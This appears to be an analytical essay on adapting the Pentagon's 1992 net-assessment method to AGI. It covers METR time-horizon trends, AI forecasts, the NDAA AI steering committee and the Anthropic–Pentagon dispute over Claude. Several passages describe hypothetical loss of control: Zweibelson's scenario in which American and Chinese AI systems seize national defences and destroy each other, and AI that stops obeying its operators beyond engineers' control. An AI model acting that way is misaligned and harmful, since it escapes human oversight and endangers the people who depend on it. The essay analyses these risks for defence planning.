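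Some writers think any such test is misguided. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) argued that conventional strategic and military frameworks cannot contain or manage AGI. He expected AGI within a decade and thought it would disrupt strategy immediately and totally. He concluded that the military profession needed a new philosophy of war, which he called "techno-eschatology", after eschatology, the branch of theology that deals with the end of the world.

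Zweibelson argues that once an AI system could write one doctoral dissertation as good as a person's, its owners could run a thousand copies, which could use what they learned to improve the system. Soon it might produce a million dissertations in a week, then in a day. Its code would also become too strange for engineers to understand, so their methods of controlling it would stop working. Most military theorists assume that technology changes how people fight but not the nature of war. Zweibelson thinks this holds only while people control their weapons.

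He illustrates the danger with a story in which OpenAI announces a preliminary AGI in late 2026 and China follows in 2027 after stealing and copying American work. In May 2030 the American system takes control of the country's defences. Within twelve hours the Chinese system decides that an attack is almost certain and acts first. The two systems destroy each other and nearly all advanced technology without directly harming any people, and leave humanity living much as it did in the seventeenth century.

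Zweibelson uses "AGI" to mean a system that greatly exceeds people in every relevant field, which most researchers call superintelligence. Negele and colleagues require only that a system match people in most economically useful cognitive work. Such a system could transform an army's planning without being incomprehensible or unstoppable, so Zweibelson's conclusions don't necessarily apply to AGI, even if they hold for superintelligence.

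Events since February 2026 have tested part of his reasoning. He wrote that AI could not yet produce a dissertation on its own that would compete with human ones, and that the world would quickly enter "AGI territory" once it could. AI systems have since solved well-known open problems in mathematics, which goes well beyond that mark. This supports his criticism of the people he calls "boomers", who expect progress to stall and AI to remain a tool. But the military balance has not changed overnight. Less than a year is too short to refute him, but the lack of a sudden change suggests that scientific output takes some time to become military power, as CNAS would expect.

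Zweibelson's story is also much more conventional than his conclusion. It involves theft of secrets, an arms race and a first strike by a side that fears it will soon lose the chance to strike. Strategists have worried about these dangers since the early nuclear age, and Krepinevich considered a similar standoff in 1992. Old ideas explain quite well how the war starts, though they might fail to prevent it.

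His argument is stronger on AI systems that stop obeying. A net assessor compares two sides and tries to understand how each one thinks. An AI system that pursued its own aims would be a third party, and war-game players could not convincingly play something whose reasoning nobody understood. Mitre and CNAS both allow for a loss of control, so they evidently thought ordinary analysis could at least include the problem. But listing it is much easier than estimating how such a system would behave, and an assessor who left it out might compare American and Chinese forces accurately and still miss the main danger.

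Zweibelson goes too far when he imagines a "phantasmal war" that people could neither perceive nor understand. No evidence could count against the claim before the war began, and a defence ministry could do little with it even if it were true. Strategists eventually worked out a doctrine for nuclear weapons, which had also seemed to make older strategy useless. They may have less time to do so for AGI, which is a reason to start adapting the old frameworks early.

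### A committee and a proposal

In December 2025 Congress told the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to consider AGI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence act, sets a deadline of 1 April 2026 and puts the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in charge of the committee. The other members include the second-ranking officer of each service, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, and the under secretaries for buying weapons, research, intelligence and the budget.

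The committee must forecast the development of AI that could lead to AGI and assess how adversaries might use AI and change their doctrine. It must also study the effects on future American commanders, including whether they could override an AI system, and write a strategy with measurable goals that can guide budgets. The deputy secretary must report the findings to Congress and publish the unclassified part by 31 January 2027. The committee's authority ends on 31 December 2027.

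This committee is the nearest official equivalent to the 1992 assessment, and it has more power to act on what it finds. Marshall sent Krepinevich's study to his superiors for "information", and nobody had to respond. The committee's members can move money and people themselves. But they also lead the organisations that would lose if the committee found their weapons obsolete. Krepinevich could name tanks and aircraft carriers as "sunset" systems because he did not need the Army and Navy to agree. A committee that includes the vice chiefs of both may find it harder to do the same.

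Congress also gave no seat on the committee to the under secretary for policy, through whom Marshall had sent the 1992 study, or to the under secretary for personnel, although Krepinevich thought promoting the right officers was essential to innovation. The secretary may add representatives from other parts of the department. The law requires the committee to meet at least every three months. If it started on the deadline and met only that often, it would meet about three times before its report was due, and its staff would have to do most of the thinking.

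Congress also left AGI undefined, so DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used a definition from IBM. Members of the steering committee could therefore agree on what AI systems can do but disagree on whether any of them "approach or achieve" AGI, the wording used in the law.

A June 2026 proposal would deal with that gap. In *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, Harrigan (2026), a member of the House of Representatives from North Carolina, proposed that the Pentagon set up an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under its chief digital and AI officer. The amendment defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts in a wide variety of fields, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, persuasion and self-improvement. The initiative's staff would define several levels of AGI, run war games, write plans for a crisis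 and consider whether the Pentagon should build AGI itself in a secure project. They would also have to work out within a year how to include their findings in the military's operational plans, which is more than anyone required in 1992.

Harrigan also addressed skills and careers. At least half the technical staff would need graduate-level education in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience, and some would spend at least 90 days at a time in AI companies. Every general and admiral would take a course on AI, including how it might change operational concepts and the design of forces. These measures might increase senior officers' support for innovation, as Krepinevich had wanted. They would do less to protect innovative junior officers, because they would not change how the services decide promotions.

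The chief digital and AI officer is responsible for getting AI into use across the Pentagon. Under the proposed initiative, the same official would also judge how much the technology mattered, whereas Marshall, at ONA, had no weapons programme to defend. Harrigan also wanted a special cell to track China and other adversaries and produce a classified assessment of their military AI at least once a year. The cell would recommend countermeasures, but its main assessment would cover only the adversaries' side, so even a detailed account of Chinese military AI could leave open whether the United States was ahead.

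## Whether the method can keep up with the pace of AI

Harrigan's proposed cell would assess foreign military AI at least once a year, about the pace ONA kept in 1992. Krepinevich circulated his assessment just under a year after its formal start and finished the fuller version a year later. That was quick for a change he expected to continue for another one or two decades. Whether it would be quick enough for AI depends on how fast AI improves and how fast armed forces can put it to use, and these two speeds may be very different.

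### Why military revolutions take so long

ONA had already studied how fast armed forces adapt. In *Speculative Analysis of RMA Velocity* (2010), a contractor for the office tried to explain why some revolutions in military affairs (RMAs) move faster than others. Precision strike and the military use of information seemed to have spread no faster than tanks and aircraft carriers had between the world wars, although the Pentagon had far more people and money than the armed forces of the 1930s.

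The contractor read existing histories, found about thirty factors that affect speed, and sorted them into eight groups.

| Group | An example |
|---|---|
| Context | German troops had fought with and against tanks in the First World War far more than American troops had |
| Problems and opportunities | Billy Mitchell, an Army airman, campaigned for a separate air force, which made the US Navy more determined to develop its own aviation |
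| Understanding | Germany set up 57 committees, with more than 200 senior officers, to study the First World War |
| Equipment | The Navy had enough aircraft to experiment with, and between 1924 and 1926 it raised the number one carrier could operate from 12 to 48 |
| Organisation | In 1921 the Navy created a Bureau of Aeronautics, its first new bureau in over 50 years |
| People | In the 1950s the Army sent colonels who were likely to become generals to flight school, and more than half of the first class did become generals |
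| Leadership | Hans von Seeckt led the German army's rethinking of war from 1919 to 1926 |
| Resources | The US Army's Ordnance Corps paid for only one experimental tank a year |

The contractor then looked for these factors in three interwar cases (German armour, American armour and American carriers) and in the two modern ones. The project was too small to collect standard data or test hypotheses, and it relied on historians having found the right causes. With thirty factors and five cases, nobody could calculate how much each factor mattered, so the list is more useful as a checklist than as a way to predict a date.

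The contractor roughly estimated that an RMA takes 30 to 40 years unless a war or similar shock speeds it up. Analysts had come to expect about twenty because their favourite examples fell between the two world wars. The US Navy's adoption of carriers probably began around 1910, and without Pearl Harbor the last steps might have taken another decade or more. By the same reckoning, precision strike and information warfare needed 30 to 50 years. All these figures depend on the chosen start date, and those for carriers and tanks also depend on a guess about what would have happened without a war.

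Some of the exceptions were very fast. The US Army had only one partly equipped armoured regiment in 1940, after two decades of almost no progress, but it fielded 16 armoured divisions by 1944. By then Germany had shown what such divisions could do, and American industry could build the tanks. Nuclear weapons went from science to use in less than ten years. Even in slower cases, individual steps could be quick. New concepts sometimes took only five years, and the German army was holding exercises for its entire force about ten years after its defeat in the First World War. So a government in a hurry can move much faster than the 30 to 40 years that seems typical when there is no urgency.

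### What slowed the last two revolutions

Desert Storm sped up both modern cases, perhaps by ten years. The contractor thought that better management could have saved another five to ten.

Much of the delay came from how the Pentagon bought equipment. JSTARS, the radar aircraft that grew out of Assault Breaker's Pave Mover, took 27 years to field. Some of the problems were technical, and for a while officers did not see the value of blobs on a radar screen. But the aircraft was also sent back for more testing after it had proved itself in the Gulf War. Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear bomber force, had little interest in conventional precision weapons in the 1980s, so some bombs for the B-2 arrived as much as a decade later than they could have.

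Information warfare was harder still, because it involved nearly every service and agency at once. Officials bought electronics as if the equipment would last for decades, and anything new had to work with a large stock of old systems. Admiral Owens and Admiral Arthur Cebrowski, who both promoted networked warfare, pushed hard for change, but no successor pushed as hard. The Pentagon also had not worked out which information was worth having. Commanders were still asking for more communications capacity, as they had in the 1960s, while complaining that they had too much data.

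The contractor's comparison of aircraft and microchips also bears directly on AI. A combat aircraft might take four years or more from first design to acceptance, and another five to reach series production. A microchip could go from design to obsolescence in two to four years. An RMA built on electronics could therefore move quickly, and the military's own procurement and doctrine would probably be what limited it. The contractor worried that the Pentagon treated speed as a temporary need of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, when it might become a lasting part of competition between states.

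### How METR measures the pace of AI

AI models now change faster than microchips did. METR measures their progress by a "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. As explained in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers pay skilled people to attempt each task and average the times of those who succeed. They then fit a curve to the model's results. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the model's horizon, the estimated chance of success is

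1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *k* controls how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

In March 2025 Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure, put the best model's horizon at about 50 minutes and found that horizons had been doubling about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months by 20 November 2026, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Going from 50 minutes to 27 hours in twenty months takes about five doublings, or one every four months, though the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

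### The 1992 timetable at today's speed

If horizons had been growing at their current rate when ONA started its assessment, they would have grown by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) over *m* months, where *d* is the doubling time in months. Counting from the formal start, ONA circulated the first version after about 11.5 months, and Krepinevich finished the second after about 23.5.

| Doubling time | Growth by the first version | Growth by the second version |
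|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 9 times | 92 times |
| 3.24 months (a tenth shorter) | 12 times | 153 times |
| 3.96 months (a tenth longer) | 7 times | 61 times |
| 7 months (March 2025 estimate) | 3 times | 10 times |

If AI keeps improving at the current rate, an office that began work when the best models could do 27-hour tasks would circulate its findings when they could do tasks of about 250 hours, or six working weeks. By the second version, the models could do tasks that take more than a year of full-time work. An expert who joined a panel in the first month would have judged a much weaker technology than the one that existed when the secretary of defense read the result.

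The table includes the middle rows because *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. The horizons were much less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current rate, an error that large shifts the date at which a model reaches a given horizon by only about four months. The people who tried the harder tasks may also have been more skilled than the rest, a possible bias that remains untested.

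This calculation cannot reliably be extended very far. Over ten years, the shortest transition that Krepinevich considered, the same rate would multiply horizons by about ten billion. A task of that length would take a person well over a hundred million working years. The trend can help forecast the next year or two, but not the period that ONA normally studied.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

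A ninefold increase in the time horizon doesn't make an army nine times better at any task. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and a clear test of success, while a commander's orders are often vague and the enemy is trying to disrupt the plan. METR likens its human completion times to those of a new employee or a freelancer, who knows little about the organisation. An experienced officer may do the same job faster by using knowledge that is not in the instructions.

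A 50 percent success rate is also low for many military jobs. GPT-5's horizon at that rate was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR tested it on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A headquarters would have to know in advance which jobs the model could do reliably.

A tenfold increase in time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks 2 to 30 minutes long were nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, the relation between task length and difficulty was close to regular, so the finding weakens comparisons with early progress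 more than it weakens the current trend.

AI is also worse at judgement than at work a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes a test in which models designed new evaluations for METR's staff. The staff found none of the evaluations useful. Deciding what to measure was also the hard part of the 1992 assessment, so the test is some evidence that AI could not yet do the work Krepinevich did.

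The largest objection concerns work inside the AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI with METR horizons estimated from the models' other benchmark scores. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If the gap stayed the same and horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, real work would trail the benchmark by about a year and a half. Naam thinks the gap is growing, but even a lag of two or three years would be very short compared with the decades precision strike needed.

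### Forecasts that keep moving

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, tries to forecast dates from such measurements. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding.

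By August the group had lost some confidence in forecasts based on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to estimate how much AI was speeding up the companies' own programmers and to project that speedup forward.

The forecast timelines became much shorter in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. In August, the earliest forecast had been Kokotajlo's, which gave a 50 per cent chance of its arriving before 2029.

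The new evidence came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached these figures.

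It is unclear whether the acceleration will continue. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that a simple extrapolation, in which each gain in speed produces the next, leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but as only moderate evidence that progress will then speed up until it produces superintelligence. A doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop AI from helping much, but such a shortage could still matter later.

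Marshall's dates had moved the other way, slipping by decades between 1992 and 1995. The AI forecasts are easier to check because the forecasters named the milestone, gave a probability and explained each change. But their milestones concern what an AI company would choose to do with its staff, so a defence ministry still has to work out what reaching them would mean for its forces.

### Whether adoption sets the pace

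Some researchers expect this last step to take up most of the time. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which separates the invention of AI methods from the making of useful products, and both from the slow process of people adopting the products and organisations changing to suit them. For example, factories gained little when owners only replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came when owners redesigned the whole factory, which took about forty years. On this view, a sudden improvement in AI models would speed up only the first stage.

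The American record with precision weapons is good evidence for this, since the forces had the weapons but never fully reorganised. The delays the contractor found in 2010 came from testing rules, old equipment and rivalry between services, and a more capable AI model would remove few of them. But Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their essay because it involves secret capabilities and has unusual dynamics. Armed forces also have a reason to hurry that factory owners lack, as the American tank divisions of the 1940s showed.

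The two schools later narrowed their disagreement. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor joined members of the AI Futures Project in publishing a list of points they agreed on in *Asterisk* magazine. Both sides accepted that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They still disagreed, mostly about how soon that would happen and how hard the remaining steps were. A year later, Newsroom America reported that Kapoor welcomed METR's harder, more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models did worse on them.

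The opposing view is that some kinds of AI could change the military balance before any service reorganises. Cyber operations are the clearest candidate. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the UK government's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. No model had completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April. However, the institute ran its December tests with the models' safeguards switched off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. The results are therefore much better evidence of rapid improvement than of how the models would perform against a defended military network.

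A cyber unit needs no new factory to use such a model. It already has people who break into networks, and it can run thousands of copies of the model as soon as it has the computers. Defenders have more to change, because they must repair or replace old systems across many organisations. In this case, slow adoption would leave a country exposed for longer to any rival that needed to adopt very little.

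AI research is the other area that might move too fast for the method, because an AI company is both the inventor and the first user of its own tools. Anthropic, for example, could use AI in its research without first winning over an established military branch. But a better model affects the military balance only once it is turned into a weapon, a plan or a successful cyberattack, and most weapons require factories, tests and trained crews.

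The adoption school has the better case for tanks, aircraft, ships and the units that use them. For cyber operations, the evidence from 2026 supports the other side at least enough that a defence ministry can't count on having decades. The 2010 study is consistent with both conclusions, because the contractor listed nuclear weapons among the exceptions that moved fast. A clear test would be a state that gained a large military advantage from AI without reorganising its forces. By December 2026, this had not happened between opponents of similar strength.

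### Which parts of the 1992 procedure could go faster

The 1992 assessment seems to have taken longer to get going than to write. The earliest panel record in the 2010 study's bibliography is from 27 January 1992, almost six months after the formal start, and a draft existed by March. An office with a permanent panel could skip most of that initial delay. Marshall's covering sheet came less than six months after the panel record. At the current pace, AI time horizons would roughly triple in that time.

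An office doesn't need to repeat the historical research when new AI models come out, because they don't change the facts of past cases such as the French army in 1940. It could keep a file of these cases ready and spend its time deciding which of them AI resembles.

An office can track the technology continuously, and outsiders already do some of this work, but it is slower than it looks. METR needs at least one or two weeks to test each model it evaluates, and it skips some. In May 2026 it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and it did not publish results from a harder set until six months later. An office that relied on one test could be unable to measure progress while time horizons more than doubled.

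The rest of the assessment could reasonably be updated every quarter, as the AI Futures Project does with its forecasts. Horizons would then grow by about 80 per cent between updates, instead of ninefold. However, senior officials could not remake a budget every quarter, and someone who had tied a purchase to the April forecast would have had to reconsider it by November. The office might do better to tell officials in advance which events should lead to which decisions. For example, it could recommend that the Pentagon replace certain networks earlier than planned once AI can break into defended ones, whenever that happens.

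Experiments are much harder to speed up. Naval officers worked out ideas for carrier warfare in board games between 1920 and 1925, but they needed a real ship and aircraft to find out how many planes a deck could hold. They had developed concepts for large carrier operations by 1929. The contractor doubted that simulations could replace this kind of work, because people discover new uses for equipment and new faults in it only by using it. Building enough copies of a weapon for such trials could take five to ten years.

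Units do not have to wait for copies of an AI model, but the best models keep improving while a unit tests an older one, a difficulty the Navy did not have. A unit that spends a year testing one model will finish when the best models have horizons about nine times longer, and some of its conclusions may already be wrong. If the Pentagon waited two or three years to experiment, as Marshall had suggested in 1992, horizons would grow between a hundredfold and a thousandfold. Units would have to begin at once and concentrate on questions that will still matter after a particular model is replaced, such as who may overrule its advice and what a headquarters does when a plan takes minutes instead of days.

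They could also practise for AI that does not exist yet by simulating it. In the 1920s the Germans, who had no tanks, used wooden models of vehicles in their exercises. Similarly, a large team of experts with plenty of time could stand in for a future AI adviser while a smaller staff learned to work with it. This would teach the staff little about how a real AI system fails, but it would show early whether the organisation could use advice that good.

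None of this helps if officers ignore the results. In a two-week exercise with 659 aircraft in 1931, the US Army Air Corps found that fighters could not stop bombers, mainly because the defenders had no early warning and nobody to direct them. It fixed both problems for a 1933 exercise, and the fighters caught the bombers by day and night and inflicted heavy losses. The Air Corps kept believing in unescorted bombers anyway, and in 1943 its successor lost crews over Germany at an unacceptable rate.

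## Whether a defence office can assess a technology built by private companies

An office that assesses AI has to study products that belong to private companies, whereas the Air Corps owned the aircraft in its exercises. AGI differs less from precision strike in this respect than it seems. Precision strike grew out of Pentagon programmes such as Assault Breaker, but in 1992 Krepinevich already expected companies to develop many of the important technologies first.

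### What Krepinevich expected from companies

Krepinevich gave three reasons. Many of the technologies had started in commercial industry. The end of the Cold War had weakened international controls on technology with both civilian and military uses. Defence research was also shrinking relative to commercial research, and he saw no sign that this would change.

He therefore wanted the Pentagon to work out which technologies it should develop itself, which it could leave to American companies, and where it could let other countries lead. He expected battle management and data fusion (combining reports from many sensors into one picture) to stay mainly in the defence sector.

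He also thought about how to rely on companies in a war. His model was the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which airlines promise aircraft to the military for emergencies. The United States would probably want similar priority access to commercial satellites, and he asked how far it could practise such arrangements in peacetime.

Krepinevich worried more about foreign suppliers. In 1956 Britain abandoned its attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal after the United States, its closest ally, put pressure on the pound. Krepinevich warned that an ally that made essential components could similarly impose a "technological veto" on the United States. He wondered whether the Pentagon would then have to plan only for short wars that it could finish before an embargo had much effect. He did not discuss a veto by an American company.

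### Who paid for the earlier revolutions

ONA's 2010 study of the speed of military revolutions, written by a contractor, found that precision strike and information technology depended on different sources of money. Companies developed the microprocessors and small navigation devices that made guided weapons cheaper, but precision strike relied on Pentagon money throughout because there was no large civilian market for related products.

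The Pentagon led in information technology from about 1950 to 1980. It built large computer systems and communications satellites, worked on networking, and helped set engineering standards. During the 1980s, by most accounts, companies began to develop the technology faster than the military did. Their growing markets also drew engineers and research money away from defence work. Private companies were therefore already taking over the information side of Krepinevich's revolution before he wrote about it.

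Military aviation between the world wars also depended on civilian industry. American aircraft makers supplied the retractable landing gear, wing flaps and variable-pitch propellers that the Navy and the Air Corps later used. When government contracts lost money, some manufacturers paid for new military designs with capital from the stock market.

Companies have also refused the military before. In 1939 and 1940 manufacturers would not enlarge their factories for the Air Corps without signed contracts, which delayed mobilisation by as much as a year. In the 1990s the Navy wanted firms other than shipbuilders to lead the design of a new warship. One of the two competing teams refused to bid, the Navy changed its plan, and then the other team refused. In the 2000s the number of companies making silicon wafers for Pentagon systems fell from about a dozen to about six, partly because the orders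 were too small to interest them.

Those companies objected to the money or the terms of the competition, not to what the military would do with the product.

### What is different about AGI

The Pentagon paid for the Assault Breaker tests, so it had the results. AI companies hold the equivalent evidence about their own models, including internal tests and plans for the next version. In the 1970s the armed services sometimes kept unflattering information from ONA, but the secretary of defense could order them to hand it over. The secretary has no such general authority over the companies.

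The Pentagon also has less say in what the companies build. Krepinevich wanted constant contact between the engineers developing military technology and the officers planning how to fight with it, so that ideas about fighting would influence research. That works well when the military is the only customer, as it is for a bomb. But an AI company trains a general model for many kinds of customer and may adapt it a little for the Pentagon.

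A company's choices about its model can still affect decisions in a military headquarters. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano (2026) of the National Defense University argue that AI systems increasingly determine which data commanders see and which options seem feasible. A guided bomb has no such influence over the officer who chooses the target. If Annett and Giordano are right, an assessor would need to know both how well a model performs and how the company trained it.

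The Pentagon's purchases give it only limited influence over such choices. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth $200 million, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. The company said that the Pentagon later labelled it a security risk, which cost it billions of dollars in business. Anthropic was suing over the label, so it had a reason to emphasise the damage. But if its estimate is even roughly right, the Pentagon had far more financial influence over Anthropic through its effect on other customers than through its own spending.

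### The dispute over Claude

The quarrel began over the terms for military use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The Pentagon had used Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, according to an April court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

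In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused two days later. These dates come from an appeals court opinion that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises.

On 27 February and 3 March, President Donald Trump and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. Judge Rita Lin noted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the ban applied even to business unrelated to the military, and she called the government's record of its reasons "slim".

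Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had set out much of the case in a memorandum. He cited Anthropic's refusal to accept the new term and its ability to change the model's guardrails and weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and said this raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Media reports in the court record linked the episode to the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch". It also argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

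The courts reached different conclusions about two designations made under different laws. On 27 August Lin struck one down, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Even Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, as Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) reports. The dispute was about what else the government could do to a company that refused its terms.

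The case was still pending in late November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear it, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree.

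For the Pentagon this was close to the technological veto that Krepinevich had feared, except that the supplier was American. Anthropic argued that it could not switch Claude off remotely. The appeals court's majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not use AI "trapped in amber". This reasoning matters to an assessor whoever finally wins the case. A bomb maker has little control over a bomb after delivery, but a military that wants to keep up with AI has to return to the company every few months for a model that may behave differently.

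A company's freedom to refuse may also shrink in wartime. In April the same appeals court declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court weighed a fairly limited financial loss to one company against having judges manage how the military obtained AI "during an active military conflict". An assessor would therefore have to estimate both what the companies would supply in peacetime and what the government could make them supply in a war.

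The dispute probably also made assessment harder. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days, which would leave its staff with less direct experience of one of the leading models. Other suppliers could conclude from Michael's memorandum that it is safer not to ask how the military uses their products. They would then know less about how their models perform in war, and the Pentagon would get less information from the people best able to explain a failure.

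The standard remedy for depending on one supplier is to have several. The Pentagon planned to put commercial models such as Grok on its classified and unclassified networks. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered Hegseth and the intelligence agencies to revise their buying procedures within 120 days so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models "from multiple vendors", according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*. Using several vendors would limit the damage if one company refused, but it would help much less if a single company reached AGI well before the others. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the September ruling, also pointed out that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

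The government could instead take control of the companies. In 2010 ONA's contractor mentioned a pessimistic scenario for the defence industry in which the Pentagon would closely manage monopolies that were almost part of the government. A similar arrangement for AI would give an assessor much better access and make refusals rare, but it could also remove the competition and private investment that have made AI improve quickly.

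### The four questions of 1992

The 1992 assessment ended with four questions for the Pentagon's leaders about finding innovations, promoting them, buying equipment and working with allies. The questions are still useful, although fewer of the answers now depend on the Pentagon.

A defence office can look for innovations partly on its own. Officers know far more than AI engineers about how a headquarters works, and they can hold a war game without any company's permission. But they also need to know what the models will be able to do in a year or two. For the 1992 assessment, ONA could bring together experts from inside and outside the Defense Department. A similar panel on AI would need people from several frontier labs, who would be reluctant to discuss their employers' plans in front of competitors.

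Krepinevich's advice on promoting innovation has lasted best, because senior officers can protect talented juniors regardless of what AI companies do. But companies can hire those juniors away, as they did when commercial computing grew, since an officer who becomes expert in AI will have well-paid alternatives to waiting for promotion.

Buying AI for experiments is in some ways easier than buying weapons, because there is no production line to set up and hundreds of military units can try the same model at once. Congress has told the Pentagon to promote "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where staff with little technical skill can try AI tools without affecting real operations. Krepinevich had worried that the buying system was too cautious for a period of uncertainty. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 was far less cautious, declaring that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly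 was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully share its users' aims.

However, an experiment can end because of a contract. A unit that had spent a year building its procedures around Claude would have had to start again in 2026. Krepinevich recommended weapons with open designs, so that forces could add new electronics without replacing the whole weapon. The same principle would favour procedures and software that let a unit change models quickly, even if the unit then made less use of any one model's strengths.

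The question about allies has changed most. Krepinevich's options, from sharing new capabilities to keeping an advantage over everyone, all assumed that the US government controlled the technology. The Pentagon gains little by lending an ally a model that the ally can buy directly, and it cannot easily stay a generation ahead of countries whose companies use the same products. It could still keep an advantage in how its forces use the models, which fits Krepinevich's view that skill in connecting systems would be hardest to copy.

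He asked how to buy from companies, but not what role they should have in strategy. A list of questions for AGI would need to include that as a fifth. Airlines in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet agree in advance what they will provide in an emergency. A similar agreement could settle, before a crisis, which uses an AI company will support. It would be hard to negotiate, since Anthropic and the Pentagon talked for months without agreeing on two restrictions.

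### Looking inside the companies

The government has some early access to new models. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which it could examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company did not restore until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice.

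Krepinevich had seen international controls on such technology weaken at the end of the Cold War. In 2026 Washington used its own controls against an American company, which showed that the government can also stop a company from selling. Any foreign customer that relied on the two models lost access to them for nearly three weeks, so America's allies may now have more reason than the Pentagon to fear a technological veto.

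Seeing a finished model 30 days early gives an assessor little warning of what will exist a year later, because at their current rate AI time horizons grow by only about 20 per cent in 30 days. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone who studies the military balance receives the test results.

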